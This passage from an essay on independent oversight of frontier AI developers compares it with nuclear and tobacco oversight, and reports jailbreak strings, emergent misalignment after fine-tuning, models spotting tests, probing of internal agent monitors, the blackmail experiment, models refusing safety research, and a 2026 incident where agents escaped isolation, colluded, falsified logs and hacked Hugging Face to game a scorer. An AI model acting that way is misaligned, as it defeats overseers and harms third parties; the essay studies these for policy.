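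People also move between developers and evaluators. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Tom Cunningham, an economist on its staff, both used to work at OpenAI. Former insiders know what to look for, as the Oak Ridge engineers did. But someone who hopes to work for a developer later has a reason not to embarrass it now. Kendall, a particle physicist with a post at MIT, had no such reason to avoid embarrassing the nuclear industry.

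METR takes no money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier developers. It was once less strict. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual lab employees if they were not senior decision-makers and provided less than half of its funding.

METR still has indirect ties to AI developers through its funders. These include Schmidt Sciences, whose co-founder Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. These ties are weak evidence of bias, especially as Tallinn signed a 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models. But people with the money and interest to fund AI evaluation often have some stake in the technology. Other evaluators may have closer ties, because developers also give grants for safety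 research. In 2023, for example, OpenAI announced $10 million in grants for work on controlling future models.

Concentration also helps watchdogs. METR could cover four of the leading developers in a single Frontier Risk Report, and the Foundation Model Transparency Index needed to score only thirteen companies. If a hundred companies trained frontier models, a nonprofit with 25 technical staff could not follow them all. Settlements are also easier to reach when there are few firms. In 1998 the four largest US cigarette makers signed an agreement with 46 states that restricted their marketing and kept millions of internal documents open to the public. An agreement with five AI developers could cover most frontier AI development in the United States.

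### Ways around the gaps

#### Open-weight models

Running an open-weight model is fairly cheap. DeepSeek's V3, from late 2024, has 671 billion weights and fits on a single server with eight high-end GPUs, which a researcher can rent for tens of dollars an hour. Training a comparable model would cost much more. DeepSeek put the computing cost of V3's final training run at $5.6 million, not counting earlier experiments, staff or the price of the chips.

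The best open-weight models are usually somewhat behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months on its index of abilities. A year earlier, it had estimated about a year using other measures, so the change in method may explain part of the difference. Both estimates compare only released models, so open-weight models are further behind the models developers use internally. The lag may also have changed in 2026.

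Some findings carry over from open models to closed ones. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to find strings of odd-looking text that bypassed the models' safeguards. They then tried the strings on closed models. The strings worked for 66 percent of harmful requests to Google's PaLM 2 but only about 2 percent of those to Anthropic's Claude 2. Both closed models had the weakness, but nobody could have predicted from the open models how often the strings would work on each.

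In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained several models on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. OpenAI's GPT-4o then gave disturbing answers to unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humans, about 20 percent of the time on a small set of selected questions. The open-weight model Qwen2.5-Coder gave such answers much less often. The team could run the experiment on GPT-4o, a closed model, without access to its weights because it used OpenAI's paid service for customising models.

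These results suggest that research on open models can show what kinds of failure to look for in closed ones. It can't establish how often a closed model fails, how well its developer's filters work or whether staff would notice a problem. A reassuring result from an open model is also a poor guide to a more capable closed one, which may be able to do things the open model can't. But a finding that an open-weight model can give someone dangerous help matters even if it applies to no other model, since anyone can download the weights and remove the safeguards. Open weights also weaken the advantage of having few firms to watch, because thousands of people can alter copies on their own computers.

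#### Donated conversations

Researchers can get user records from the users themselves. In 2024 Wenting Zhao and colleagues published WildChat, a collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT. They gave people free use of the chatbot in return for permission to record the conversations. People can also download their ChatGPT history and give it to a researcher, which helps in studying someone who believes the chatbot harmed them.

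Such collections help researchers discover what can go wrong and how a conversation develops, but they are poor for estimating how common these problems are. WildChat's users had found the service on Hugging Face, so they were probably more technical than most, and they knew that researchers were recording them. A collection from people who came to harm has the opposite bias, because it overrepresents harmful conversations. Even if a million more users donated their conversations, researchers could not check OpenAI's figure of 0.15 percent unless the donors resembled other users.

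#### Public computing programmes

Governments have started to buy or borrow computing power for researchers. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened in Bristol in July 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips. The US National Science Foundation launched a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in January 2024. California's SB 53 creates a group to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster, but that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

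A few thousand chips are plenty for testing models and training small ones. A university could use them to compare two training methods, for example, which would be an improvement on eight GPUs, but it could not reproduce a frontier model. Public programmes can also still rely on industry. The American pilot depends partly on contributions from companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

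#### AI tools for checking

AI may narrow the staffing gap by doing some of the checking. Epoch AI used it to translate 18 of the 68 Erdős problems into Lean, and Bloom then reviewed the translations. METR has released Hawk, its software for running large numbers of tests, and at least one government unit uses it. Anthropic offers a free tool, Petri, in which one model plays a user and tries to provoke bad behaviour from another.

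These tools help most where answers are easy to verify, as with a proof in Lean. Verifying that a model will behave well is much harder. METR calls sampling a model's behaviour with tools like Petri the simpler part of that work. The harder part is that models can often detect a test and behave better as a result, so an outsider could run a million tests and still get a misleading result. METR is considering highly realistic simulations that a model might not distinguish from ordinary use, but it isn't sure anyone can build them.

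## Release cycles faster than outside review

A developer may replace a model before an outsider has finished a serious test of it. Critics of older industries usually had years. Boston Edison waited five years for Pilgrim's operating licence, and the plant then ran until 2019. A new drug commonly spends six or seven years in human trials, and the FDA takes up to another year to review the results. Rosiglitazone had been on sale for eight years when Nissen and Wolski published their analysis, and doctors were still prescribing it widely.

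Frontier models change much faster. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 tests into an index of models' abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. Between then and June 2026, 17 models took the lead, each holding it for less than 100 days, with a median of about seven weeks.

Most outside methods take longer than that. In 2016 the data scientist Daniel Himmelstein found that journals in PubMed, a database of medical research, typically accepted a paper about 100 days after receiving it. The hearings on emergency cooling lasted a year and a half, and a US federal lawsuit that goes to trial usually takes about three years. Courts can be quicker when a dispute is purely legal. The Calvert Cliffs ruling came less than eight months after the AEC issued its final rules, which is still more than twice as long as any model since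 GPT-4 has led the index.

Epoch AI's count somewhat overstates how fast the lead changes, because any gain in score counts as a new lead. For example, GPT-5 lost first place after 61 days to GPT-5 Pro, a more expensive version of the same model, which scored 150.5 to GPT-5's 150.0. The margin of error on each score was several points. Models also stay in use after they lose the lead, so a late review finding can still help their users. But individual companies release models almost as often as the lead changes. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, with four numbered versions in between. These releases were 52 days apart on average.

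### How long evaluators get before a release

Third-party evaluators can avoid some of the delay by testing a model before its release, but they then have to fit their work into the developer's schedule. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a blog post by miclchen, collects published figures on how long evaluators get. Miclchen used an AI model for the research and only spot-checked the results, but quotes a source for nearly every figure. UK AISI in the table is the British government's AI Security Institute.

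| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo | Less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
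| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

METR received its first version of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before the release. SecureBio ran its biology tests on two versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, finishing two weeks before the release.

Under the EU's code of practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most such tests. Of the eight cases here, METR's work on GPT-5 came closest, with 17 business days from first access to preliminary results. These cases may not be typical, because developers don't say how long many other evaluators had.

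Charnock and colleagues point out that with more time, evaluators can design tests for a particular model, fix faulty ones and rerun them. But the developer has to assign staff to oversee the work for longer and may have to delay the release.

A short deadline can prevent an outside reviewer from reaching any conclusion. Anthropic gave Apollo a first version of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the release. Apollo found that the model often recognised its tests as tests, and expected that better experiments would take significant time to design. Apollo therefore gave no formal assessment.

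### One evaluation as a timeline

METR published a list of dates for its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. The list also includes the releases that came shortly before and after the model.

- 4 November 2025: METR receives an early version of the model.
- 5 November: METR gets access to the model's written reasoning and sends OpenAI a list of questions about how it trained and uses the model.
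- 7 November: METR receives a second version.
- 10 November: OpenAI answers the most important questions.
- 11 November: OpenAI tells METR that the second version is the final one.
- 12 November: OpenAI warns that a bug may have affected the results and that METR should ideally repeat its tests.
- 14 November: METR sends OpenAI a draft report.
- 18 November: Google releases Gemini 3 Pro, which takes the lead on Epoch AI's index.
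- 19 November: OpenAI releases GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and METR publishes its report.
- 11 December: OpenAI releases GPT-5.2, which scores about four points higher on the index than GPT-5.1 had a month earlier.

METR nominally had two weeks, but it collected its published results for the final version only two days before it sent the draft, after the bug warning. It estimated that the model would succeed half the time on programming tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours 42 minutes, with a wide uncertainty range of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

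OpenAI released its next numbered model 22 days after METR's report, but METR had written the report to cover later models too. METR projected the recent rate of improvement in OpenAI's models six months ahead. At the top of the projected range, a model in April 2026 would succeed half the time on tasks of about 13 hours. METR judged that such a model would still be very unlikely to speed up AI research tenfold or to sustain itself outside human control.

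The projection started 60 days before the release, because OpenAI might already have been using equally capable models internally by then. A forecast like this can cover a successor that no outsider has tested yet, though METR warned that a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could make it wrong.

### Risks that arise before release

Even a long test of the finished model would come too late for some risks. In January 2025 METR argued that testing before release suits products that mainly endanger their users, such as cars and toys. A powerful model can endanger other people while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal its weights, employees could misuse it, or it could pursue goals nobody intended. Stopping training doesn't remove the risk of theft, because the weights already exist.

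A test just before public release could not have prevented the Medicare intrusion, for example, because the agent was internal. METR recommended that companies test for dangerous abilities before using a model widely in-house, and earlier if possible. UK AISI has suggested testing whenever a model in training surpasses the best existing one, and again after release if the developer makes a major change, such as giving the model new tools.

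Older regulators reviewed projects at these earlier stages. A utility needed a construction permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to operate it. Since the 1960s, American drug companies have had to submit their plans to the FDA before testing a new drug on people, and they now have to wait 30 days before starting. An AI company needs no comparable permission to train a model or use it internally.

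Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) applies the argument to training itself. Apollo is worried about scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer didn't intend. A scheming model can escape detection only if its reasoning is too obscure for people to follow and it avoids misbehaving when they could catch it. A model might meet only one of these conditions halfway through training and both by the end. If so, the earlier version would contain evidence of scheming that the final one doesn't.

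The developer might also hide the evidence by accident. Staff might notice alarming passages in a model's written reasoning and train it on more acceptable examples. Each correction may be sensible, but after many rounds the model may have learned only to write more reassuring reasoning.

Apollo therefore wants outsiders to test saved versions from different stages of training, inspect the training data, and read a log of what the developer's staff noticed and changed. They could do this while training continues, without delaying the release. Apollo admits that it is very uncertain whether scheming is easier to spot during training, and that nobody has yet seen a model scheme in this sense outside experiments. It also plans to carry out such assessments itself, so it would benefit from demand for them. Its November agreement with OpenAI should give the method a first trial, but critics can't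 use the method unless a developer invites them.

### Does speed defeat outside scrutiny?

A critic who wants to stop a particular AI model will usually be too late. The reactor critics were too late to stop Pilgrim, but their objection still mattered after the plant opened because they had challenged criteria that covered many reactors, and the final rule applied to plants already operating. Outsiders can similarly make their work on AI last longer by studying things that change more slowly than the models.

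Outside reviewers could test successive models for the same trait. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research while working as research assistants in a simulated AI company. The researchers confirmed no sabotage, though Sonnet 4.5 and the pre-release Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research.

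By the time the study came out in April 2026, Anthropic had already released Opus 4.6. However, UK AISI improved the tests and used them on pre-release versions of two more models, Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. The method stayed useful longer than the first results, because finding no sabotage in one model is only weak evidence about its successor.

Outsiders can also judge a company's practices. In spring 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood employees later did the same at OpenAI, with a similar result, according to METR's list of publications. A company may use the same monitoring system for several models, so a weakness in that system can matter for longer than a flaw in one model. If the company fixes the weakness, outsiders need to check the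 new version.

Slow reviews are less of a problem when they examine reasoning that a company could reuse for later models. On 8 May, three weeks after Anthropic released Opus 4.7, METR published its criticism of the research section in Anthropic's February risk report. But METR had objected to how Anthropic supported its conclusion, and Anthropic could have repeated the same reasoning for the next model. METR reviewed Anthropic's August report in October and November, after the release of Opus 5.5.

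A broader version reviews each company at regular intervals, as auditors check a firm's accounts every year without waiting for a new product. METR said in its November 2025 progress report that it would assess each company "as an entity", and it designed the Frontier Risk Report as the first round of a recurring process. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second round from August to October 2026.

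Regular reviews can cover models that a company never releases, and the evaluator doesn't have to finish before a launch. But in the five months between METR's two rounds, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, among other models. Companies would need to report major changes between reviews, and evaluators would still need to test unusually capable models individually.

### The 2026 pauses and the case for a notice period

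These replies all take the pace of releases as given, but several companies slowed down in 2026. In August OpenAI began a two-week pause in training meant to prepare its latest models for release, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

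In September OpenAI announced a wider pause in training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced the pause to an agent that had bypassed a network filter during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On 28 September Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits.

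OpenAI and Anthropic each made these decisions about their own models and could reverse them. No outside watchdog could order a pause or decide when it ended. The Commerce Department had that power when it forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, but it gave outside watchdogs no say either.

The pauses lasted several weeks, about as long as the 20 business days in the EU's code, which suggests that developers could tolerate a minimum notice period. California's SB 53 currently lets a developer publish its report on a new model on the day of release. The American AI Security Act would create a 30-day wait, but for the NSA's benefit. A law designed for outside review would have to give independent evaluators access to the model during the wait, because they can't test a model from an announcement alone.

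The wait should also start only once the developer has settled on a final version. OpenAI settled on one for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max eight days before the release and reported the bug a day later. A rule would need exceptions for minor updates and urgent security fixes, and it would put companies at some disadvantage against foreign rivals that don't have to wait. Twenty business days is a little over half the average gap between OpenAI's releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, though the company could train the next model during the wait. To address the risks METR described, companies would also need to wait before using a model widely inside their own offices.

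## Warning of harms that have not happened

Outsiders seldom find actual damage, even when they have enough time to test a model. Critics of frontier AI mostly warn about events nobody has seen, such as a terrorist using a model to help make a virus, or AI agents escaping human control. A company can reply that nothing of the kind has happened, and a US federal court usually requires an injury before it will hear a case. The reactor critics got the same reply, because no commercial reactor had melted down when they began issuing warnings.

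### Three kinds of warning

Campaigners against smoking could point to deaths that had already happened. The Surgeon General's 1964 report drew on studies that had followed more than a million men, and found that average smokers developed lung cancer nine to ten times as often as non-smokers. There were so many cases that the report could conclude smoking caused lung cancer without explaining exactly how.

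Reactor critics had no deaths to cite, but they and the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) agreed on most of the physics, including that fuel without cooling water would melt. By 1966, according to the American Nuclear Society, experts had also recognised that a molten core in a large reactor might breach the containment building. The Union of Concerned Scientists and the AEC disagreed about whether the emergency water would arrive in time. Engineers could test parts of that question by heating fuel rods or breaking a small pipe.

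People disagree even about the mechanism by which loss of control of AI would happen. In the usual account, training gives a model a goal its developer didn't intend, the model conceals this during tests, copies of it gain access to computers or money, and people fail to stop them. Researchers dispute whether training produces lasting hidden goals, and whether a very capable model could use its abilities to gain power over people trying to contain it. They haven't agreed on an experiment that would settle either question.

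Some AI warnings don't have this problem. The warning about AI and biological weapons is closer to the one about reactors, because biologists know what a dangerous virus does and the dispute is mainly about how much a model would help someone make one.

### The Reactor Safety Study

People who agreed on how an accident could happen still could not reliably estimate its probability. In 1957, after polling experts, the AEC put the yearly chance of a disastrous accident at around one in a million per reactor, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. In the mid-1960s a contractor with little operating data could say only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of reactor operation, which could mean two a year with 1,000 reactors. A second estimate ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion, and the AEC's staff concluded that these figures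 were useless. General Electric later put the chance that a reactor's emergency shutdown system would fail when needed at about one in 400 trillion, while the AEC's staff put it at one in 1,000.

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, to do better. His team used fault trees, which start with an accident and work backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency pump fails once in every 100 attempts. If the two failures are independent, they coincide once in 100,000 years. But if a fire breaks out once in 10,000 years and disables both the pipe and the pump, the accident becomes about eleven times as likely, and the engineers will miss this unless they think to include the fire.

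The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) took three years and about $4 million. Its executive summary put a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in 5 billion, against one in 4,000 for a motor accident. It also estimated that accidents killing many people were about 10,000 times more likely outside the nuclear industry than within it. That comparison left out cancers that would appear years later, and it set well-measured risks, such as plane crashes, beside a calculated risk of something that had never happened.

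AEC commissioners approved the full study in 1973 after Rasmussen gave them a rough estimate of one in a million for a meltdown with serious health effects. The more detailed 1974 draft was less comforting, putting the yearly chance of any meltdown at one in 17,000 per reactor. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and single causes that disabled several systems at once, rather than the catastrophic failures regulators had focused on.

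The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) was a book-length critique of the Reactor Safety Study. After Congressman Morris Udall complained about the study's executive summary, the NRC appointed a review panel under the physicist Harold Lewis. The panel praised the study's method but could not tell whether its accident probabilities were too high or too low. It concluded that the study had greatly understated its margins of error and that Rasmussen's team had sometimes evaded valid criticism. In the NRC's *Statement on Risk Assessment and the Reactor Safety Study Report* (January 1979), the commissioners withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and said they no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable.

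The industry drew a different conclusion from the same numbers. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, from the electricity companies' research institute, argued that the study could have understated the risk by at most a factor of four and had probably overstated it.

Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve had stuck open, and operators who misread their instruments cut back the emergency water. The containment building held, and little radiation escaped. In the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study*, the agency's historian recounts that Rasmussen's team had identified a small leak and operator error among the main dangers, and that the accident revived the NRC's interest in his method. Resources pointed out that Rasmussen's team appeared not to have considered other parts of the accident, especially the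 hydrogen bubble in the reactor.

The critics were right that a meltdown was a realistic danger, but they concentrated on the wrong sequence of events. The 1972 dispute was about a large pipe break and emergency cooling that might not work. At Three Mile Island the leak was small, and the emergency cooling started as designed, but operators turned it down. Although both sides agreed on the mechanism, neither predicted the accident in detail, so critics of AI should expect to get details wrong too.

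### What clean years prove

A record without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If the chance of a disaster is p every year, and the years are independent, the chance of n years without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest yearly risk consistent with the record at 95 percent confidence, which is about 3/n. After 100 years without a disaster, one can therefore exclude only yearly risks above about 3 percent. A yearly risk of 1 percent would still produce such a record more than a third of the time.

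Reactor engineers could add up the operating years of all their plants. By 1975 American power reactors had run for perhaps 200 reactor-years without a meltdown, which ruled out risks above about 1.5 percent per reactor per year. To show that the risk was below Rasmussen's estimate of one in 17,000, they would have needed 51,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, or about 1,000 years with the 50 plants then running. By the time of Three Mile Island, the total was between 400 and 500 reactor-years. If Rasmussen's estimate was right, the chance of any meltdown by then was only 2 to 3 percent. The accident was therefore a reason to suspect that the estimate was too low, although a single event can't establish a rate.

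AI has a much shorter record. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so models at least that capable have been available for less than four years. The 3/n approximation is poor for so few years, but the exact formula gives an upper limit of a little over 50 percent a year. Nobody in the debate claims that the risk has been that high, so the clean record is little help in settling the disagreement.

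Counting each of the billions of conversations people have had with AI models as a trial would make n far larger, but it would violate the calculation's assumptions that trials are independent and the risk stays the same. Copies of one model share their faults, and a developer may replace the model within weeks. Billions of harmless conversations with older models are poor evidence about agents that can work for days with access to a company's computers. The calculation doesn't support the critics either, because a clean record is what one would see if the risk were zero.

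### Laboratory demonstrations

Researchers can try to provoke the behaviour they fear. In 2025 Anthropic had 16 models from several developers each handle email at a made-up company. In one scenario, the emails showed that an executive planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96 percent of runs.

The experiment shows that a model can behave in a way its developer tried to prevent. It gives little indication of how often a deployed model would do so, because the researchers had deliberately removed most of the other options and put the compromising email where the model would read it. Anthropic said it knew of no such case in real use. When the researchers asked the model to consider whether the scenario was a test, it used blackmail in 55 percent of the runs where it wrote that the scenario was real and in about 7 percent of those where it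 wrote that the scenario was a test.

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at UK AISI compared this kind of research to 1970s attempts to teach apes language (*Lessons from a Chimp*, 2025). The ape researchers relied too much on striking anecdotes, often lacked control groups, and described the animals' behaviour in human terms. The comparison is a useful criticism of methods, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. The Idaho cooling tests were also artificial, but engineers had equations for relating a small core to a large one, and no one has an equivalent for relating a staged scenario to a real company.

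### A randomised trial with novices

The dispute about biological weapons suits a controlled trial better, because researchers can measure how much AI helps people with harmless versions of the same laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial. It recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. A random half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous biology switched off. The participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff assessing the results didn't know who had used AI.

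| Result | With AI (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 4 (5.2 percent) | 5 (6.6 percent) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks | 68.8 percent | 55.3 percent |

Neither difference was statistically significant, though the one for growing cells came close. The AI group got further through the intermediate steps of most tasks. When the researchers pooled all five tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

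The result is reassuring about a large effect but provides little evidence about a moderate one. The team had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group to finish, but far fewer did, which left the trial with only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The participants were beginners with four hours of training in how to use AI, and the researchers warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case. They published it in February 2026, six months after the last session, and developers had released several newer models by then.

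Even so, outsiders can repeat a trial like this. Another laboratory could run the same tasks with newer models and more participants, and sceptics and critics could agree in advance on how large an effect would matter.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In a precursor incident, part of a feared larger failure occurs but does limited harm. Some of these incidents are unplanned. The most important unplanned one so far began on 7 July 2026, when OpenAI started a large test of its models' hacking skills. Agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face's internal systems.

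Most of what outsiders know comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR researchers and one from Redwood carried out. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent were copies of an internal research model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available.

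Many of the agents had impossible tasks. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to check their methods. They then spent days looking for ways to fool that scorer, and METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have cheated successfully on the first day.

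Fortune (2026) reported an earlier, simpler explanation in July, that the agents had been looking for answers to the test. It quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". METR revised that explanation a month later, which is a reason not to base a large argument on the first account of an incident.

The table compares METR's findings with the steps in the usual account of how people could lose control of AI.

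| Step | Evidence from the incident |
|---|---|
| Agents break limits that people set | Clear. The agents' reasoning acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. |
| Separate agents work together | Clear. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. |
| Agents conceal what they do | Partial. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified entries, all apparently small tests. |
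| Agents pursue lasting goals of their own | Little. Nearly all the work was aimed at passing the test. |
| Agents resist people who try to stop them | None. When Hugging Face cut off access, some agents wrote that they would wait. |

The falsified entries matter because investigators rely on the records that contain them. But Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, wrote that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

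METR's evidence has gaps, too. OpenAI limited the investigation to the attack itself, so METR did not study whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse, or how training had produced the behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR thought a full investigation of such causes could take weeks or months. The material was also far too much for three people to read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR found errors in the analysis and expected that it had missed others.

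Sceptics can explain all this without assuming hidden goals. OpenAI gave persistent agents impossible tasks, trained them to get high scores and failed to isolate them properly. A critic can accept this and still worry, because companies will keep giving agents difficult tasks and making security mistakes. Both sides would learn more from the next incident. The sceptics' explanation looks sufficient if better isolation ends the problem, but hidden goals become much more plausible if agents get around each fix and start concealing it from people.

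OpenAI's response is also a real example of a developer overlooking early problems, which some theories of AI catastrophe rely on. OpenAI's technical report shows that agents had used the same software to communicate in May and that their activity caused an outage in early July. OpenAI paused some tests, made repairs and restarted about a day before the agents set up their main message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or did not act on.

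### Acting early or waiting

In 1980 the British writer David Collingridge described a dilemma in controlling technology. Early on, a society can change a technology easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people depend on the technology and it is hard to change.

The case for precaution starts from harm that people can't undo. After Three Mile Island, the NRC could change its rules and improve operator training because the accident had killed nobody. A society that permanently lost control of its most capable AI systems would have no such chance to correct its mistakes. Delay, by comparison, means losing some years of benefits. It takes decades without an accident to rule out a serious risk, so waiting for statistical proof amounts to deciding not to act. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion a year and would prevent a loss of $1 trillion. It is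 worth having if the yearly chance of the loss is above 1 percent, and even a century without the loss couldn't show that the chance was below that.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case on the other side in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, because companies and governments are slow to reorganise around a new technology. That leaves time to notice and correct failures. They also distinguish a system's ability from its power, because even a capable system can do only what people give it access to. Engineers already have ways of containing unreliable systems, including monitoring, restricted permissions and automatic shutdown. In their view, drastic measures such as limiting who may build powerful models could make society less safe by concentrating the technology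 in a few companies and leaving everyone else less prepared.

They have argued separately that estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. A good estimate needs either a record of similar events or a tested theory of how the event would happen, and neither exists for AI catastrophe. Experts' forecasts vary enormously, which supports the point. Rasmussen at least had failure rates for pumps and valves, and reviewers still rejected his overall risk estimate. My trillion-dollar example has the same weakness, because anyone can justify almost any measure by making the imagined loss large enough.

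Early action can also do harm that nobody notices. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear power had prevented about 1.8 million deaths from air pollution since 1971 by replacing fossil fuels. If so, each reactor delay caused by fear of accidents may have led to deaths. Early action may also prepare for the wrong failure, as happened during the long dispute over large pipe breaks.

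The sceptics' case seems strongest against irreversible restrictions that rest on one theory of how AI will fail. It is a weaker argument for waiting, because waiting depends on people noticing failures in time, and OpenAI had two months of warning before the Hugging Face attack. Reporting incidents, preserving records and repeating trials such as the biology one are a small burden compared with a ban, and they would help whichever side is right. Outside watchdogs can ask for these measures now without first winning the argument about catastrophe, although some results may be too dangerous to publish in full.

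### What a failed prediction costs

A bad forecast hurts an outside critic more than a regulator, because the critic has little except credibility. When the NRC disowned the executive summary, opponents of nuclear power got a "psychological boost", as The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* put it, but the agency kept its legal powers. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Famines that decade killed far fewer, and people who want to dismiss environmental warnings still quote him.

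Vague warnings avoid this embarrassment, but nobody can learn from them. If a critic predicts that AI will cause a catastrophe at some point, a year without one doesn't count against the claim. When a prediction includes a date and a probability, people can learn from it even if it turns out to be wrong. Before the biology trial, experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 percent of the internet group and 27 percent of the AI group would finish the core tasks. They were too optimistic about the novices and much too confident that AI would help, so they now have a reason to adjust their views about that generation of models.

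The wording of a warning also affects how much a critic loses if the harm does not happen. The Union of Concerned Scientists could more easily defend its claim that the Atomic Energy Commission lacked proof that emergency reactor cooling would work than its claim that the cooling was likely to fail. A critic of AI can similarly say that a developer has not shown that it can control its agents, which requires less evidence than saying the agents will escape.

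Critics can also predict the smaller events that should come first if their theory is right. METR did something close to this in May 2026, when its Frontier Risk Report warned of small rogue deployments inside AI companies. The agents that attacked Hugging Face two months later organised without permission on a scale that surprised OpenAI, though they were not quite rogue deployments, because OpenAI had launched them.

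## Watching firms that warn about their own products

Many predictions of AI catastrophe come from the companies building the technology. In May 2023 Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Companies in earlier industries usually disputed the danger, and their critics learned to use those denials.

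### How denial helped tobacco's critics

On 4 January 1954, cigarette makers published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 American newspapers. They said there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer, promised to put people's health above every other consideration, and offered to pay for research. According to the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*, the committee they set up offered lucrative work to scientists willing to cast doubt on the evidence.

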